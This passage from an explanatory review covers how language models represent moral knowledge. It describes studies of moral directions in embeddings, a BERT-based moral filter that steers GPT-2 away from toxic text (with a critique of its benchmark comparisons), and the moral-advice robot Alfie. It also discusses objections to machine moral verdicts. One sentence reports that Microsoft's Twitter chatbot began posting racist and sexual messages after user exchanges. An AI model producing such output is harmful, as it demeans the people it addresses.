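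Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers on three small open models to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, with one classifier for each of six concerns (the same five plus liberty). In the smallest model, the six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts such as tense and topic. The moral directions therefore share a component but do not form a single axis. They distinguish moral from neutral subject matter, not approval from disapproval, so the shared component is not simply BERT's moral direction. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the component is moral or merely emotional, a doubt that also arose about pleasantness in the Moral Choice Machine.

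Newer models have also had trouble with small changes of context. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a word or two in each of 30 scenarios from moral psychology. People's average rating of a man cutting off an elder's beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when "to shame him" became "to shave him". The ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, barely changed, from −3.9 to −3.82. It also rated closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito" almost as harshly as closing it on an elderly neighbour. These results from a small, older model do not show that the best models of late 2026 make the same errors.

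Larger models agree with people's verdicts more often, though not always for the same reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 items from ETHICS and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of them. For everyday actions that they judged wrong, people and models also chose reasons from a list of ten, such as harm or a broken promise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two people's reasons averaged 0.42, and the overlap between a person's and a model's averaged 0.35, a figure that includes four weaker open models. The gap is modest, since people who agreed on a verdict often chose different reasons too.

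## Tests in use: filtering toxic text and the robot Alfie

The Darmstadt group tested its moral scores in a text filter and a robot. The filter was meant to keep a language model from writing toxic text, meaning text that an automatic tool rates as rude, disrespectful or hateful. The robot, Alfie, answers moral questions aloud. The filter is part of the main study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. According to its contribution statement, Schramowski ran and analysed the filter experiment, while Turan helped design the study as a whole and interpret its data.

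### How the filter chooses words

GPT-2 writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word it knows, and the next word normally comes from a random draw among the likeliest. The filter adds a check before the draw:

1. GPT-2 supplies a shortlist of likely next words.
2. BERT's moral direction gives a score to the whole text so far with each candidate added.
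3. The filter drops every candidate whose text scores below a threshold t.
4. If fewer than five candidates remain, the filter keeps the five with the highest scores, so that GPT-2 always has something to choose from.
5. GPT-2 draws the next word from the remaining candidates, and the process starts again.

Because the score applies to the whole text, the filter can allow a word in one sentence and reject it in another, which a list of banned words cannot do. The filter also needs only GPT-2's shortlist and leaves the model unchanged, so it should work with other models. The group could not try it on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, because OpenAI sold access only to the finished text. Instead, they gave GPT-3 the questions from Turan's studies, with "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?" as worked examples. Its answers agreed with the participants' majority on 86.48% of the questions, compared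 with 53.98% for random answers.

Schramowski tested three thresholds. The lowest, −0.5, was meant to exclude subjects such as murder and rape, and 0 to exclude everything negative, including lies. The highest, 0.5, was meant to push the text towards approved behaviour. Without the filter, GPT-2 completed the prompt "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with an obscenity. With the threshold at 0, the completions began with "out-of-towner" and "employee or contractor". At 0.5 they began with "angel in my life" and "honest person". The filter removed the complaint along with the insult. The main results measure only toxicity, so they do not show how often the filter changed what a text was about or made it less coherent.

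### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, some harmless and some toxic. A language model completes each opening several times. The Perspective API, an automatic rater that websites use to moderate comments, then scores each completion from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. The table shows the chance that at least one of several completions is toxic. The last column covers text the model wrote without an opening.

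| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original settings | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, the group's settings, filter off | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| List of banned words | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| DAPT | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Filter, t = −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Filter, t = 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Filter, t = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

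DAPT trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. PPLM uses a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to push GPT-2's internal activity away from toxic text as the model writes. The group had results for PPLM on only 10,000 of the prompts.

For toxic prompts, the filter more than halved the chance of a toxic completion, from 0.71 to 0.31 at threshold 0. The chance was 0.87 with GPT-2's original settings, but the group had also lengthened the model's shortlist to give the filter more choice, and these new settings gave 0.71 without the filter. The filter's result was well below the figures for DAPT and PPLM, but its lead is less certain because both of them started from the original settings.

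The number of attempts may also have differed. The benchmark's standard is 25 completions per prompt, according to Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, whereas the Darmstadt group generated ten. If every completion had an independent 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion would be

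- 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% with ten attempts
- 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72% with 25 attempts.

The group recalculated the rivals' figures from the benchmark's published data but did not say whether they used only ten completions per prompt. If they used all 25, the table overstates the filter's advantage over its rivals. That mismatch could also explain why, in the two GPT-2 rows, the group's settings made GPT-2 look less toxic with prompts but more toxic without them. The comparison between filter on and filter off does not have this problem.

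Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 hardly helped with toxic prompts. One likely reason is that a toxic opening lowers the score of every continuation, so the rule about keeping five candidates would often leave the same five words at either threshold. The filter did reduce the worst cases. GPT-2 produced at least one completion with a toxicity above 0.9 for 9.82% of the prompts, DAPT and PPLM for about 2.6%, and the filter at threshold 0 for 1.17%.

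All these figures depend on the Perspective API, and the Darmstadt group doubted that it was free of bias. If the API and BERT both treat a harmless subject as negative, the filter scores better for avoiding it. The API's ratings also change over time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number counted as toxic had fallen by about 46% since 2020, from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring also changed some published rankings of models, and they advise researchers to rescore all texts together before comparing methods. The Darmstadt group appears to have used the benchmark's older scores for the rival methods and newer ones for its own text. The gap was probably only a few months, so the effect may be small. The group published its generated text, so others could check.

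The filter also blocks more than toxic text. The authors reason that toxic language always violates social norms, so a score for norms should catch it. But plenty of text about norm violations is not toxic, such as a news report of a murder. BERT's errors could also make the filter block harmless text. "Eating meat" scored −0.6 in the main study, so if the phrase kept that score in a recipe, even the most lenient threshold would steer GPT-2 away from it.

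### Alfie, a robot that answers moral questions

Turan's contribution is clearer in the work on Alfie. Turan and colleagues presented the robot in October 2020 at the International Conference on Multimodal Interaction, in a two-page paper with Turan as first author and Schramowski as an equal contributor. Dustin Heller, Philipp Lehwalder, Jonas Müller and Steven Pohl had programmed the first version.

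The paper begins with a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter, which started posting racist and sexual messages after many exchanges with users. Turan and colleagues thought a moral score could help prevent such incidents. But a score that comes only from text is hard to correct when it is wrong, so they wanted a machine that could ask people whether they agreed with the score.

Alfie runs on a Furhat, a commercial robot with an animated human face, a microphone and a camera. Users have to phrase their questions in a set form, such as "Should I kill time?" The robot's software turns the speech into text and sends it to a separate server, because the robot's computer is not powerful enough to run the language model. The server calculates a moral score between −1 and 1 with the group's BERT-based method from 2019. Alfie answers "no" if the score is below −0.1 and "yes" if it is above 0.1.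 Scores in between count as neutral.

The server also compares the question's embedding with those of eight emotions: anger, confusion, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, satisfaction and surprise. The closest emotion determines Alfie's facial expression and the pitch and speed of its voice. Alfie also moves its head as it answers.

This design discards most of the information in the score. An action at 0.11 and one at 0.9 both get a "yes", and the paper gives no reason for putting the cut-offs at 0.1. The emotion comes from a separate calculation, so it may not fit the answer. For example, a question about comforting a grieving friend could be closest to "sadness" even if the answer is "yes".

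From time to time, Alfie asks whether the user agrees with its answer and stores the reply. In a training mode, it asks the user questions from a database. The researchers planned to use the disagreements to retrain the model, perhaps during a conversation. They describe no safeguard against malicious replies, although Microsoft's chatbot had gone wrong after interacting with users. They also report no evaluation with users, so it is unknown how often people agreed with Alfie or whether their corrections would have improved it.

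Turan and colleagues also hoped the robot could read a user's disagreement from gaze, body movement and facial expression instead of asking explicitly. Turan's comprehension experiment offered some support for this, but its classifiers worked person by person, and a robot in a public place mostly meets strangers. People may also react differently when they disagree with a moral answer than when they learn they got a quiz question wrong.

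### The exhibition in Worms

In 2021 Alfie went on display at the city museum in Worms, Germany, in an exhibition marking the 500th anniversary of Martin Luther's appearance before an imperial assembly in the city. There, on 18 April 1521, Luther had refused to take back his writings against the Church's authority. The exhibition ran from 3 July to 30 December, according to its brochure, *Hier stehe ich. Gewissen und Protest*, on the website Worms erleben. The exhibition traced the idea of freedom of conscience from Luther to figures such as Sophie Scholl, who resisted the Nazis, and Nelson Mandela.

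Furhat Robotics, in *Providing moral guidance with a robot*, says Alfie was at the end of the exhibition's timeline, where it represented the present and possible future of moral decisions. Visitors could ask it questions. In the company's examples, Alfie answered "No" to "Should I kill someone?" and "Yes" to "Should I kill time?". The company attributes the robot to "the research group around Dr. Cigdem Turan", although Kersting heads the lab.

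The museum's brochure does not mention the robot, but the publisher Worms Verlag lists artificial intelligence among the themes of the accompanying book, *Gewissen und Protest*. The company's account includes no visitor numbers or results from the conversations.

A robot that gives answers was an odd fit for this exhibition. According to Worms erleben's *Here I stand. Conscience and Protest*, the organizers wanted visitors to find their own answers to questions such as climate change and equal rights, "to the best of their knowledge and belief", but Furhat Robotics writes that its robot "gives moral guidance to visitors".

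Schramowski, Turan and their co-authors later ruled out that use, writing in the main study that language models do not show what is actually right or wrong and "should not be used to give actual advice". The journal version of the study appeared after the exhibition had closed. Alfie was a research demonstration, and its makers wanted to see how people react to the values that text contains. But somebody who asks "Should I?" and hears "No" has received advice, at least in form. Whether visitors understood the answer as a summary of what people write would have depended on what the museum told them.

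### The objection to moral verdicts from machines

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to any program that issues moral judgements. Their main example is Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Can machines learn morality?* Unlike the Darmstadt group's models, Delphi learned directly from a large collection of situations that people had judged. It answers questions with "yes", "no" or a short phrase such as "It's okay".

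Part of the criticism is that the questions are ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what a person wants, what would serve their goals or what the rules require, and Talat and colleagues regard only the last as an ethical question. Delphi's training data mixed such meanings, so it gave the same kind of answer to a health question, about drinking coffee while pregnant, as to moral questions. Alfie has a similar problem, because "Should I kill time?" is more naturally a question about prudence than about morality. Short questions also leave out most of the situation. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

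Their deeper objection is that a model can at best reproduce what the people behind its data would have answered at the time of collection. In their view, ethics develops through debate and dissent from accepted norms, and an average of existing opinions cannot replace that process. For example, a program trained on the accepted views of 1521 would probably have produced the answer that Luther should recant.

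A program also cannot take responsibility for its verdicts, so it is unclear who should be accountable for a harmful one. For these reasons Talat and colleagues call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They reject the task itself, so a higher correlation with people's answers would not resolve their objection.

The Darmstadt group can reply that it describes norms rather than setting them. The main study uses "morality" to mean the norms that people express, and its authors deny that they want to teach machines right and wrong. Talat and colleagues accept much of this distinction. They classify the Darmstadt papers as research on what language models already represent, separate from systems that produce moral prescriptions.

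The reply applies to the comparisons between BERT's scores and people's answers, but not to Alfie. Delphi's developers also called their model descriptive, but Talat and colleagues rejected this because a moral judgement states how things ought to be. A program that makes such a judgement therefore promotes a norm, whatever its developers intended. By that standard, Alfie's "no" is also prescriptive, even though nobody trained the underlying model on moral verdicts.

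Although the filter gives no advice, it goes beyond describing moral norms because it restricts what GPT-2 can write. BERT absorbed these norms from books and Wikipedia, and nobody chose or reviewed them. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* acknowledges part of this problem, calling the reliance on a second model trained without supervision both an advantage and, from an ethical perspective, a downside. It proposes an interactive system that would let people inspect and correct what a model has learned.
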